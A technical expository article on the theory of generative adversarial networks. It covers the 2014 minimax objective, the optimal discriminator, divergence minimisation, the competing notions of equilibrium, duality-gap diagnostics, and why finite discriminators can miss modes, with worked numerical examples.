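# GAN training as a minimax game: equilibrium, convergence and the learning of a surrogate subspace

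## The game between generator and discriminator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning model that learns to produce new samples resembling its training data, such as photographs of faces. It consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into artificial samples, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell real samples from artificial ones more reliably, and adjusts the generator to make them harder to tell apart. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police.

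A GAN learns a probability distribution. The real samples come from a distribution p_data, which has no known formula and is available only through a finite set of samples. The generator G maps a vector z of random noise, usually Gaussian or uniform, to a sample G(z), and p_gen denotes the distribution of G(z). Because p_gen rarely has a usable formula either, we cannot directly compute how far it is from p_data. Instead, we can train a classifier, called the discriminator D, on samples from both distributions and measure how well it tells them apart.

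### The 2014 objective

Goodfellow and colleagues put both networks on a single objective:

V(G, D) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is the average over real samples x in the first term and over noise z in the second, and log is the natural logarithm. D returns a probability, so neither term can exceed zero. A value of V near 0 means the discriminator gives the correct label a probability near 1 for almost every sample. A discriminator that returns ½ for every sample gives V = log ½ + log ½ = −log 4, about −1.386.

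Training the discriminator raises V and training the generator lowers it, which gives the minimax problem min over G of max over D of V(G, D). The order of the min and max matters, and solving the problem means first finding the highest V that any discriminator can reach for each generator, then choosing the generator for which this value is smallest. The game is zero-sum, meaning that any gain for one player is an equal loss for the other.

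Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that the discriminator minimises the standard cross-entropy loss of a two-class classifier, with real samples labelled 1 and generated samples labelled 0. The distribution of generated samples changes while the discriminator learns, whereas in ordinary supervised learning both classes stay fixed.

### The best discriminator for a fixed generator

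Hold the generator fixed and suppose that D may be any function at all. Written as an integral over all possible samples, the objective is

V = ∫ [p_data(x) log D(x) + p_gen(x) log(1 − D(x))] dx.

The choice of D at one point x has no effect on the integrand at any other point, so one can maximise at each x separately. Put a = p_data(x), b = p_gen(x) and y = D(x). The expression a log y + b log(1 − y) has slope a/y − b/(1 − y), which vanishes at y = a/(a + b). The expression is concave in y, so this is its maximum. Hence

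D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x)).

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, interprets the formula for D* as a Bayes classifier. If a fair coin decides whether to show a real or a generated sample, D*(x) is the probability that a given sample x is real. Rearranging gives D*/(1 − D*) = p_data/p_gen. A well-trained discriminator therefore estimates the ratio of the two densities, even though no one can write down either density. In his tutorial, Goodfellow treats this estimate as what distinguishes GANs from other deep generative models. The 2014 derivation left open whether other discriminators might do equally well. Biau, Sangnier and colleagues (2018), in *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs*, proved that D* is the only maximiser, provided p_gen is positive almost everywhere.

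### What the generator then minimises

Two standard measures of difference between distributions enter at this point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over draws x from p. It is zero only if p = q, and it changes when p and q swap places. The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes the asymmetry by comparing both distributions with their even mixture m = (p + q)/2, a construction that *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) sets out for beginners:

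JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

It lies between 0, for identical distributions, and log 2 ≈ 0.693, for distributions with no overlap.

Now substitute D* into V. The first term becomes the average of log[p_data/(p_data + p_gen)] over real samples, the second the average of log[p_gen/(p_data + p_gen)] over generated ones. The denominator in both equals 2m. Pulling the factor 2 out of each logarithm leaves −log 2 twice, and what remains is KL(p_data‖m) + KL(p_gen‖m). So

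max over D of V(G, D) = −log 4 + 2·JSD(p_data, p_gen).

The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The ideal solution is therefore p_gen = p_data, where D* = 1/2 everywhere and V = −log 4.

In an example with only two possible outcomes, each makes up half the data, but the generator produces the first far too often.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|
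| p_data | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| p_gen | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| D* | 0.357 | 0.833 |
| log D* | −1.030 | −0.182 |
| log(1 − D*) | −0.442 | −1.792 |

Weighting the log D* row by p_data and the log(1 − D*) row by p_gen gives V ≈ −1.183. This is 0.203 above the −1.386 of pure guessing, and half of that excess is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, about 0.102. Calculating the divergence directly gives the same result, since the mixture is (0.7, 0.3) and the two KL divergences, 0.087 and 0.116, have a mean of 0.102. The last row of the table is −1.792 for outcome 2 and −0.442 for outcome 1, so the generator can lower V by shifting probability towards outcome 2, which also brings p_gen closer to p_data.

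### Why this is not yet a guarantee

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that training reaches the minimum. For any fixed discriminator, V is a weighted average over p_gen and therefore linear in p_gen. A maximum of linear functions is convex, so the maximum of V over all discriminators has no local minima that aren't also global. If the discriminator reaches its optimum before each update, and each update moves p_gen a sufficiently small step downhill, p_gen must converge to p_data.

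Huang and Zhang (2022) thought the 2014 argument did not adequately describe the path from an initial guess to the data distribution. In *GANs as Gradient Flows that Converge*, they give a differential equation that continuously changes a density to reduce its Jensen–Shannon divergence from p_data, and prove that the density converges to p_data over time. Their theorem, like the 2014 argument, applies to densities, not network weights.

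The 2014 argument rests on three premises, and real training breaks every one of them.

A network with finitely many parameters has limited capacity, so it can represent only some distributions. Biau and colleagues stress that the data in GAN applications are usually too complex to lie within the generator's family, so the best one can hope for is the member of the family with the smallest divergence from the data distribution. They proved that exactly one such member exists under several conditions, including that the family is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its distributions. Even the family of single Gaussians is not convex, since a mixture of two different Gaussians is not a Gaussian. With restricted families, the game may also have no equilibrium.

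Goodfellow and colleagues did not train the discriminator to optimality at each step, because that would take too much computation and, on a finite data set, would overfit. In their experiments the discriminator took a single step per generator step. Even a perfect discriminator stops being optimal as soon as the generator changes. In the two-outcome example, if D* is frozen at (0.357, 0.833) and the generator minimises V completely, it puts all its probability on outcome 2, and V falls to about −2.398. The formula above would then give a divergence of −0.506, which is impossible. The true divergence has risen from 0.102 to 0.216. *GANs beyond divergence minimization* (2018) describes training as cycling in this way between an approximate divergence and a quantity that is not a divergence. Small generator steps limit the damage, which is why the original argument requires them.

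*Updates made on distributions.* Training changes the generator's parameters θ, and p_gen depends nonlinearly on θ. A function that is convex in p_gen can be nonconvex in θ, with many local minima. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this in their paper, but said that the networks performed well enough in practice to be reasonable to use without the guarantee. The current textbook description, in Dong's *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that the objective is nonconvex in the generator's parameters and nonconcave in the discriminator's, so the classical minimax theorems do not apply.

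The Jensen–Shannon result thus identifies the equilibrium of the ideal game but gives little information about how training reaches it. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (Fedus, Rosca et al., 2017) argues that most ways of approaching the equilibrium do not reduce the divergence at every step, and that GAN training need not have the same difficulties as gradient descent on the divergence.

### The algorithm

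The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Let ψ be the discriminator's parameters. One round of the 2014 algorithm runs as follows.

1. Draw a small batch of real samples and a batch of noise vectors, and pass the noise through the generator.
2. Estimate V on these batches and move ψ a short way up the gradient. Repeat steps 1 and 2 k times in all; Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, the cheapest choice.
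3. Draw fresh noise and move θ a short way down the gradient of the second term of V. The first term does not contain θ.

With step size h, the two moves are

ψ ← ψ + h ∇_ψ V,  θ ← θ − h ∇_θ V.

This is gradient descent-ascent, and it is stochastic because each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the true gradient. In the simultaneous version, both players' steps are computed from the same old parameter values, whereas in the alternating version the generator's step uses the discriminator that has just been updated. In his tutorial, Goodfellow judged that simultaneous steps, one for each player, worked best as of late 2016, and reported that extra discriminator steps usually brought no clear improvement.

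Step 3 uses no real samples, and the gradient reaches θ only through the discriminator, so the generator learns about the data only from the slope of D at its own samples. A poor or uninformative discriminator therefore directly harms the generator.

### The non-saturating loss

Early in training, generated samples look nothing like the data and D(G(z)) is close to zero. The term log(1 − D(G(z))) is then nearly flat with respect to s, the discriminator's raw score before it is converted to a probability by D = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The slope has size D, so at D = 0.01 the generator receives a signal of 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the generator instead maximise E[log D(G(z))]. The slope of log D has size 1 − D, or 0.99 for the same sample. Researchers call this the non-saturating loss because it stays steep when the generator is doing badly.

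With this replacement, the game is no longer strictly zero-sum. Suppose that D rises from 0.1 to 0.2 on a generated sample. The generator's loss, −log D, falls by 0.693, but the discriminator's loss on that sample, −log(1 − D), rises by only 0.118. Because these changes don't cancel, no single function V describes both players. Fedus and colleagues note that the published experiments in the 2014 paper already used the non-saturating loss, and that later implementations made it the default. The theory, however, mostly concerns the original minimax game.

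Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the minimax and non-saturating games have the same fixed point. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues, 2020) showed that this is true for an unrestricted generator, because minimizing any sensible divergence then gives p_gen = p_data, but not in general for a generator with limited capacity. Both losses push any single sample in the same direction, but the minimax loss weights samples by D and the non-saturating loss by 1 − D, so the average gradients can point in different directions. With an optimal discriminator, the non-saturating gradient lowers a different divergence from the minimax game's, KL(½p_data + ½p_gen‖p_data), up to a constant factor.

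Shannon and colleagues checked this on a problem small enough to plot. The data came from a mixture of two one-dimensional Gaussians and the generator was a single Gaussian, so a perfect fit was impossible. They trained for 4,000 generator updates, with five discriminator updates before each. The original loss led to the minimum of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the non-saturating loss led to the minimum of a different divergence. The test covers only a two-parameter generator, but that is enough to refute the general claim that the two losses have the same fixed points.

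### Jacobians and eigenvalues

To study whether training settles down, researchers look at the update direction near a solution. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, write the objective in a general form,

L(θ, ψ) = E[f(D_ψ(G_θ(z)))] + E[f(−D_ψ(x))],

where D_ψ now returns an unbounded score that is high for generated samples. The choice f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)) gives back the 2014 objective, and a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 1/2. The update direction is v = (−∇_θ L, ∇_ψ L), down for the generator and up for the discriminator. Training can rest only where v = 0.

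Each entry of the Jacobian of v is the rate at which one component of v changes as one parameter changes. Close to a solution, the Jacobian determines almost everything about the motion. Each eigenvalue λ has a direction in which multiplying by the Jacobian is the same as multiplying by λ. Eigenvalues can be complex, in which case the real part describes growth or shrinkage and the imaginary part describes rotation. One simultaneous step of size h multiplies a small error in such a direction by about 1 + hλ. Nearby runs return to the solution if |1 + hλ| < 1 for every eigenvalue. A small enough step satisfies this condition exactly when all the eigenvalues have negative real parts.

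In ordinary minimisation the Jacobian of the update direction is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real and there is no rotation. *The Numerics of GANs* (Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger, 2017) traces the special difficulty of games to the loss of this symmetry. The terms that couple the two players appear with opposite signs because one player descends where the other ascends. For the made-up objective L = ½θ² + 2θψ − ½ψ², whose solution is θ = ψ = 0, the update direction is (−θ − 2ψ, 2θ − ψ) and the eigenvalues are −1 ± 2i. With step size h = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance to the solution by 0.92 and the run spirals inwards; at h = 0.5 the factor is 1.12 and it spirals outwards. The run converges only if h is below 0.4, whereas without the coupling term 2θψ the limit would be 2. If the real parts of the eigenvalues were zero, only the rotation would remain, and simultaneous steps of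 any fixed size would move away from the solution.

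## Which points count as an equilibrium

The eigenvalues of the Jacobian determine whether training returns to a resting point, but not whether that point is a solution of the game. Game theory has several definitions of a solution, and for GANs a point can satisfy one but not another. Let x be the generator's parameters and y the discriminator's. The generator is trained to lower a shared objective f(x, y), and the discriminator is trained to raise it.

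A Nash equilibrium is a pair (x*, y*) from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. For every x and y,

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*).

The ideal GAN solution, where p_gen = p_data and D = ½ everywhere, is a Nash equilibrium. No other discriminator achieves a higher V against this generator. Changing the generator alone can't lower V either, because V equals −log 4 for any p_gen when D = ½ everywhere.

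### Rock-paper-scissors and the minimax theorem

Many games have no such pair. In rock-paper-scissors, let f be 1 if the maximiser wins, −1 if it loses and 0 for a tie. For every pair of moves, at least one player could have done better by switching, because a player who lost or tied could have won with a different move. If the minimiser moves first, the maximiser can see the move and beat it, so min max f = 1. In the opposite order, max min f = −1. In any game max min f is at most min max f, since seeing the opponent's choice before moving can't hurt. A Nash equilibrium can exist only if the two are equal.

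They become equal if the players randomise. When each plays every move with probability 1/3, the expected payoff is 0 and neither can improve on it. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many moves has an equilibrium in randomised choices. Each player now chooses a list of probabilities from a set that is convex and compact (closed and bounded), and the expected payoff is linear in each player's list. Later extensions, notably Maurice Sion's theorem of 1958, weaken the linearity condition. An equilibrium exists if both sets of choices are convex and compact and f is continuous, convex in x and concave in y.

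The 2014 GAN objective is convex-concave when the players choose functions, but not when they choose network weights. Swapping two hidden units of a well-trained generator, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. If the objective were convex in the generator's weights, the point halfway between the two lists would do at least as well. But there the two units have identical weights, so the network has in effect one fewer unit and can do worse. The same argument rules out concavity in the discriminator's weights.

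If each player can randomise over whole networks, an equilibrium exists provided that f is continuous and the weights stay within a compact set. Each player's strategy is then a probability distribution over networks. A mixture of several generators can approximate the generator's distribution, but ordinary GAN training uses a single generator.

### When the generator moves first

In a sequential solution, or Stackelberg equilibrium, the generator chooses x first, anticipating the discriminator's best reply. Let φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y) be the value after that reply. Then x* minimises φ, and y* maximises f(x*, y), but x* need not be the generator's best reply to y*. The 2014 problem is to find such a pair. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, call it a global minimax point and note that one always exists if f is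 continuous and both sets of choices are compact.

A small function separates the definitions:

f(x, y) = −x² + 4xy − 2y².

For fixed x, the slope in y is 4x − 4y, so the best reply is y = x, which gives φ(x) = x². A generator that moves first therefore chooses x = 0, and the origin is the sequential solution. The origin is not a Nash equilibrium, because with y fixed at 0, f equals −x², and the generator can lower f from 0 to −1 by moving x from 0 to 1. If y then changes to its best reply of 1, f rises to 1, which is worse for the generator than staying at the origin.

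This game has no Nash equilibrium, because for any fixed y the function falls without limit as x grows. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2022), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, explain the mismatch with the standard theorem that a point is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it solves the game in both orders of play. The example has no solution when the discriminator moves first. Even when both orders have solutions, the solutions can differ. For x⁴/4 − x²/2 + xy, the solution has x = 0 and value 0 when the generator moves first, but x = ±1, y = 0 and value −1/4 when the discriminator moves first.

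### Local solutions

Gradient training only searches near its current point, so researchers need local versions of these definitions. A local Nash equilibrium satisfies the Nash inequalities for all x and y within some small distance of (x*, y*). At a local Nash equilibrium in the interior of the allowed region, both gradients must be zero, and f must not curve downward in any x direction or upward in any y direction. The symbols f_xx, f_xy and f_yy denote the blocks of second derivatives of f. A point where both gradients are zero is a local Nash equilibrium if f_xx is positive definite and f_yy is negative definite. The origin in the example is not a local Nash equilibrium, because f_xx = −2 there.

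These conditions never involve f_xy, the coupling between the players, and so they take no account of a reply. Jin and colleagues proposed the local minimax point instead. The pair (x*, y*) is one if, for every small enough δ and all x and y within δ of it,

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ max over y′ within h(δ) of y* of f(x, y′).

Here h(δ) is the discriminator's room to reply. It may be much larger than δ, but must shrink to zero along with it. Both gradients must again be zero, and a sufficient second-order condition is that f_yy is negative definite and

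f_xx − f_xy f_yy⁻¹ f_yx is positive definite.

This matrix is the curvature of the objective in the generator's parameters when the discriminator always gives its best reply. In the example it equals −2 − 4 · (−1/4) · 4 = 2, the second derivative of x², so the origin is a local minimax point.

Whether the generator gains by leaving the origin depends on how far the discriminator can move in response. In the example, if y may move at most ε from 0, the generator loses by moving x up to about 3.4ε and gains by moving it further. The discriminator must therefore be able to move at least 29% as far as the generator to prevent a gain. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for continuous f, a local minimax point is also a local Nash equilibrium precisely when there is one fixed neighbourhood of x* within which the generator cannot gain by moving, however small ε becomes.

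Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, but the weaker requirement doesn't guarantee that one exists. Jin and colleagues give three counterexamples:

- sin(x + y) has no local Nash equilibrium. Wherever its gradient vanishes, it curves the same way in x as in y, so one of the players is at its worst choice.
- y² − 2xy, with both variables between −1 and 1, has no local minimax point. The sequential solutions are x = 0 with y = 1 or y = −1. At y = 1 the generator gains by raising x slightly, and only a jump to y = −1 would punish it.
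- 0.2xy − cos y, with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π, has sequential solutions at (0, π) and (0, −π), but neither is a resting point. The slope in x is about 0.63 at the first and −0.63 at the second. Moving x either way makes one of the discriminator's two peaks higher, which is why x = 0 is optimal.

In the last example, the gradient is not zero at the global solution, so a gradient method started there would leave it. This cannot happen when minimising a smooth function, because the gradient is always zero at an interior global minimum. Jin and colleagues proved that a global solution is also a local minimax point if every local maximum in y is a global one and f is strongly concave in y around it. Neural discriminators are not guaranteed to meet these conditions.

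The second-order test can also fail where f_yy is singular, meaning that f is flat to second order in some y direction. For −x² + xy³, the origin is a local minimax point, even though the only nonzero second derivative there, f_xx = −2, suggests that the generator can lower f by moving away. A discriminator that can move by ε can raise f to ε³|x| − x², which is positive for small nonzero x. Zhang and colleagues extended the conditions to such cases, which matter for GANs because discriminators with redundant weights have flat directions.

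### GANs without a Nash equilibrium

*GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) gives counterexamples that, unlike those above, are GANs. It starts from Gaussian data with mean zero and standard deviation σ > 1 in every direction. The generator is linear, G(z) = Wz + u, where z is standard Gaussian noise and W cannot lengthen any vector, so the generated distribution is always narrower than the data. The limit on W imitates the regularisation used on generators in practice.

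Consider the one-dimensional case with σ = 2 and a generator that is correctly centred and as wide as the limit allows (W = 1, u = 0). The optimal discriminator D* assigns a sample at 0 a probability of 0.33 of being real and a sample at 3 a probability of 0.94, because values far from the centre almost always come from the wider data distribution. With D* fixed, the objective that the generator minimises is strictly concave in u and has its maximum at u = 0, so the generator can lower it by shifting all its samples left or right. The generator can also improve by shifting its samples at every other allowed W and u, because the objective has no local minimum in u against the matching optimal discriminator.

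This argument covers the original GAN and its generalisation to many other divergences, provided that noise and data have equal dimension and the discriminator can be any function. Farnia and Ozdaglar also treated Wasserstein GANs, in which a restricted discriminator returns an unbounded score, and the best value it can achieve measures the cost of transporting one distribution onto the other. They proved that the version with squared-distance cost has no Nash equilibrium, and that it doesn't even have a local one when the discriminator is quadratic. For the ordinary version, in which the discriminator's slope is at most 1, they proved that there is no Nash equilibrium in one dimension.

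A Nash equilibrium can exist even when the generator cannot match the data. Both Wasserstein games have one if the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce (σ < 1, and W stretches every direction by a factor of at least 1). All these games have one when the generator can match the data exactly. Farnia and Ozdaglar do not find the exact-match result very reassuring, because in practice the data are a finite training set, and matching it perfectly would mean memorising it.

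To see whether real networks behave like the constructions, they trained three kinds of GAN on MNIST handwritten digits and CelebA celebrity faces. Two were Wasserstein GANs, one that limited the discriminator by clipping its weights and one that penalised its gradient. The third used the original objective with spectral normalisation, which caps how much each discriminator layer can stretch its input. After 200,000 generator updates, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator alone for up to 10,000 more. If training had reached a local Nash equilibrium, the objective could not have fallen, but it fell quickly in all six experiments and the images deteriorated.

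A run that had not reached a stationary point would also fail this test. Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan (2021), in *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap*, added a check on curvature. They trained a spectrally normalised GAN for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, until it produced convincing images. They then computed the largest eigenvalues of f_xx, the block of second derivatives with respect to the generator's parameters. Some were negative, which violates the second-order condition for a local Nash equilibrium whether or not the gradient had vanished. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that training a useful GAN need not end at a Nash equilibrium, although they don't show where it does end.

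### Proximal equilibria

Farnia and Ozdaglar suggest a compromise in which the discriminator may reply, but pays for the distance it moves. They replace the objective by

V_λ(G, D) = max over D′ of [V(G, D′) − (λ/2)‖D′ − D‖²]

and define a λ-proximal equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of this new game. At λ = 0 replies cost nothing and the sequential solutions return. As λ grows towards infinity the discriminator can no longer afford to move, which leaves the ordinary Nash equilibria. The sets are nested, so a point that passes at one λ passes at every smaller one. In the example function, with plain distance as the cost, the best paid reply to x turns f into −x² + 8x²/(4 + λ). The origin is therefore a proximal equilibrium exactly when λ ≤ 4.

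| Solution | What must hold at (x*, y*) | Origin of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Neither player gains by any change of its own | No |
| Local Nash | Neither player gains by a small change of its own | No |
| Sequential (Stackelberg) | x* is the best choice after y's best reply | Yes |
| Local minimax | The same, for small moves and small replies | Yes |
| λ-proximal | x* is the best choice after a reply that costs more as λ rises | Yes, if λ ≤ 4 |

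For neural networks, Farnia and Ozdaglar measure the distance between two discriminators by how much their gradients differ on real samples. They prove that the best generator in a Wasserstein GAN gives a proximal equilibrium for some positive λ. For the squared-distance version, the proof assumes that the optimal discriminators for all possible generators form a convex set, which there is little reason to expect of neural networks.

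In a repeat of the freezing experiment with the proximal objective at λ = 0.1, the objective and the images barely changed in five of the six cases. In the sixth, the gradient-penalty GAN on faces, the objective still fell, but only about a third as much as before. This test is easier to pass by construction, because the discriminator gets 50 optimisation steps to respond to each generator move. Still, the contrast with the original experiment supports the idea that trained GANs depend on the discriminator's ability to respond.

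They also trained GANs directly on the proximal objective. On CIFAR-10, the Inception score, an automatic rating of image quality and variety, rose from 5.12 to 5.72 for the smaller spectrally normalised network and from 2.52 to 4.23 for the larger weight-clipped one. Proximal training used 20 discriminator steps per generator step, against five in ordinary training, so part of the gain may come from the extra steps.

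### Which definition suits GANs

Jin and colleagues argue that GANs are formulated as sequential games, in which the generator is chosen first and the discriminator then tries to tell its samples from the data. This seems right as a description of the goal, and the Jensen–Shannon result depends on it. The game with the narrow Gaussian generator above has no Nash equilibrium, but under the sequential definition its equilibrium is the generator closest to the data.

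Neither definition describes training, where each generator step treats the discriminator as fixed, as in a simultaneous game, but the discriminator then takes a small step in response. Jin and colleagues showed that strict local Nash equilibria attract nearby runs of gradient descent-ascent when the steps are small enough, whatever the ratio of the two step sizes. But for any fixed ratio, some games have other attracting points that are not local minimax points in either order of play, and some have local minimax points that repel. The attracting points become the local minimax points only in the limit of an infinitely faster discriminator, apart from degenerate cases where f_yy is singular.

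The idea behind proximal equilibria is the closest to actual training, since λ limits the discriminator's reply. However, nobody has derived λ from the step sizes of an actual training run, and the definition compares the generator with every alternative, not only nearby ones. The local minimax condition is probably the most useful of the five for judging where a trained GAN has stopped. Failing the Nash test is not evidence that training went wrong. The choice of definition matters less if the generator can match the data exactly, because p_gen = p_data with D = ½ satisfies all five.

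### Measuring the distance to equilibrium

A GAN's loss curves say little about progress, because each player's loss depends on a changing opponent. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, proposed tracking the duality gap instead:

DG(x, y) = max over y′ of f(x, y′) − min over x′ of f(x′, y).

The gap is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating. It is never negative and is zero at a Nash equilibrium. In the two-outcome example of the previous section, with p_gen = (0.9, 0.1) and its optimal discriminator, the best discriminator value is −1.183 and the best generator reply brings V to −2.398, so the gap is 1.215. If the generator switches to the correct (0.5, 0.5) while the discriminator stays fixed, the gap is still 1.012, because the generator could lower V further against that discriminator.

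Grnarova and colleagues showed that the duality gap is never smaller than the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and generated data, so a small gap implies a good generator. A good generator can still have a large gap, as the value of 1.012 for a perfect generator shows. *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) notes that computing the gap exactly is NP-hard, and in practice researchers estimate the maximum and minimum that define it with a limited number of gradient steps.

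A GAN's duality gap can stay large even after training settles at a sequential solution. At the origin of the example function the gap is infinite, since f(x, 0) = −x² has no minimum. Sidheekh and colleagues therefore replace f in the gap's second term with its proximal version, which lets the discriminator adjust to each generator. (They omit the factor ½ from the penalty, so their λ is half of Farnia and Ozdaglar's.) This proximal duality gap is zero at every proximal equilibrium. They proved that it is at least the generator's divergence from the data minus the smallest divergence its family can reach, so a gap of zero means the generator is as good as its family permits. At λ = 0 the gap no longer depends on the current discriminator and only measures how far the generator is from the best one.

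They compared both gaps with the Fréchet inception distance (FID) during the training of a weight-clipped Wasserstein GAN. FID compares features of real and generated images and is lower for better generators. On CIFAR-10, the correlation with FID was 0.21 for the ordinary gap and 0.74 for the proximal one. On faces it was 0.26 and 0.70, and on digits 0.85 and 0.96. Grnarova and colleagues had reported a high correlation between the ordinary gap and FID on natural images, so the ordinary gap's usefulness appears to depend on the GAN and on how one estimates the gap.

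Raising λ on the trained networks also gives a rough measure of how far each is from a Nash equilibrium. The proximal gap stayed near zero for λ between 0.01 and 1 on all three data sets. It rose sharply once λ passed about 10 on CIFAR-10 and faces, but only beyond about 10,000 on digits, which suggests that the digits network had settled much closer to a Nash equilibrium.

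## Finite networks, finite samples and missing modes

All of these definitions describe an equilibrium in terms of the objective's value. Concluding that the generator has learned the data also requires the result that V = −log 4 only when p_gen = p_data, which assumes that the discriminator can be any function and that the averages are taken over unlimited samples. Real discriminators have a fixed number of parameters and learn from a finite training set. Work from 2017 found that a discriminator close to the ideal leaves the generator nothing to learn from, and that a limited one can fail to detect that a generator leaves out most of the data.

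### When the discriminator wins outright

Photographs fill very little of the space of possible images. A 64 × 64 colour picture has 12,288 numbers, and almost every setting of them looks like static. The generator's output also fills very little of this space. If the noise z has 100 entries, the outputs G(z) form a set of at most 100 dimensions, which has zero volume in the 12,288-dimensional image space. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved this for generators built from standard network layers.

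Two thin sets rarely coincide. Two curves in a plane, for example, usually cross at isolated points, and a tiny random shift destroys any longer stretch they share. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that when real and generated data lie on sets like these, some discriminator outputs 1 for almost every real sample and 0 for almost every generated one, and is flat around almost all of them. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then at its maximum, log 2, however close the two sets are.

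The generator learns only from the slope of D at its own samples, so it learns nothing from a flat discriminator and almost nothing from a nearly perfect one. If D's value and slope differ from those of a perfect discriminator by less than ε in total, the generator's gradient under the original loss is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M measures how strongly the samples respond to θ.

To test this, Arjovsky and Bottou trained a DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN for images, for 1, 10 and 25 epochs. Each time, they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy reached 1, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations, even after 25 epochs, when the generated images looked good. In the best case, the generator's gradient shrank by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 iterations of discriminator training. With the non-saturating loss, the gradient grew but became noisier,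 and steps along it made the images worse.

They proposed adding random noise to both real and generated samples, which thickens the two sets until they overlap. They also suggested a different way of measuring distance.

### Parallel lines and the Wasserstein distance

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates the problem with a one-parameter generator. The real data are points (0, u) in the plane, with u uniform between 0 and 1, so they form a vertical line segment. The generator produces points (θ, u), which form a parallel segment shifted horizontally by θ.

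For any non-zero θ the segments share no point, so the even mixture m has half the density of the data everywhere on the real segment. There log(p_data/m) = log 2, which gives KL(p_data‖m) = log 2. KL(p_g‖m) is also log 2 by the same argument, where p_g is the generated distribution. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the two, is therefore log 2 whether θ is 5 or 0.001, and drops to 0 only at θ = 0. Its gradient is zero for every non-zero θ, so gradient descent on it cannot move θ toward 0.

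The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is the least cost of moving the probability mass of one distribution until it matches the other:

W(p, q) = min over γ of E[‖x − y‖].

γ is a transport plan, a way of pairing draws x from p with draws y from q. In the example, all the mass must move at least |θ| to cross the horizontal gap, and moving it straight across covers exactly that distance. So W = |θ|, which falls steadily as the generator improves.

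Searching over all transport plans is impractical, but a classical duality theorem gives the same number in another form:

W(p, q) = max over f of E_p[f(x)] − E_q[f(x)],

where f ranges over all functions whose slope is at most 1. For the parallel lines with θ > 0, the best f is minus the horizontal coordinate, and the difference of averages is 0 − (−θ) = θ.

In a Wasserstein GAN, a neural network called the critic replaces f, and the generator is trained to reduce the difference. Arjovsky and colleagues updated the critic five times per generator update and clipped every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each critic update. Clipping bounds the critic's slope by some constant, and the constant only rescales the distance. They called clipping a "clearly terrible way" to impose the limit, and later versions instead penalise the critic's gradient, a method discussed in the next section.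 Because W has a useful slope almost everywhere, they recommended training the critic to optimality, which would ruin the training of an ordinary GAN.

Arjovsky and colleagues also wrote that an optimal critic makes it impossible for the generator to lose modes. That is right if the critic can be any function with slope at most 1, since W is zero only when the distributions are equal. But trained critics are far from optimal. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) found that Wasserstein GANs do not approximate the distance between the two distributions, so an accurate estimate of W can't be the reason they work. It also found that approximating the distance between small batches more closely gives worse samples.

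### How few images can fool a discriminator

Computing the Wasserstein distance exactly from a training set would not solve the problem either. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, considered a Gaussian in d dimensions with variance 1/d in each direction. For large d, two independent draws almost always lie about √2 apart. With high probability, the Wasserstein distance between two sets of samples from this Gaussian is therefore at least 1.1, unless the size of the sets grows exponentially with d. A generator that had memorised the training set would look perfect by this measure and score better than one that had learned the true distribution exactly.

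What GAN training actually reduces is a weaker quantity, which Arora and colleagues call the neural net distance:

d(μ, ν) = max over D of |E_μ[D(x)] − E_ν[D(x)]|,

where D ranges only over the networks available as discriminators. Let these have p parameters and give scores between 0 and 1, and let L bound how fast the score changes with the parameters. Then the distance between two sets of samples is within ε of the distance between the underlying distributions, with probability at least 1 − e^(−p), once each set contains

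m ≥ c · p · log(Lp/ε)/ε²

samples, for some universal constant c. Objectives with a logarithm need extra constants for its range and steepness.

The theorem limits overfitting, but it also implies that the neural net distance can fail to detect a lack of variety. Let μ be the data distribution, and suppose a generator only ever produces the same m images, drawn once from μ. By the same bound, the neural net distance between this generator and μ is at most ε, even if the data has exponentially many modes and the generator misses nearly all of them.

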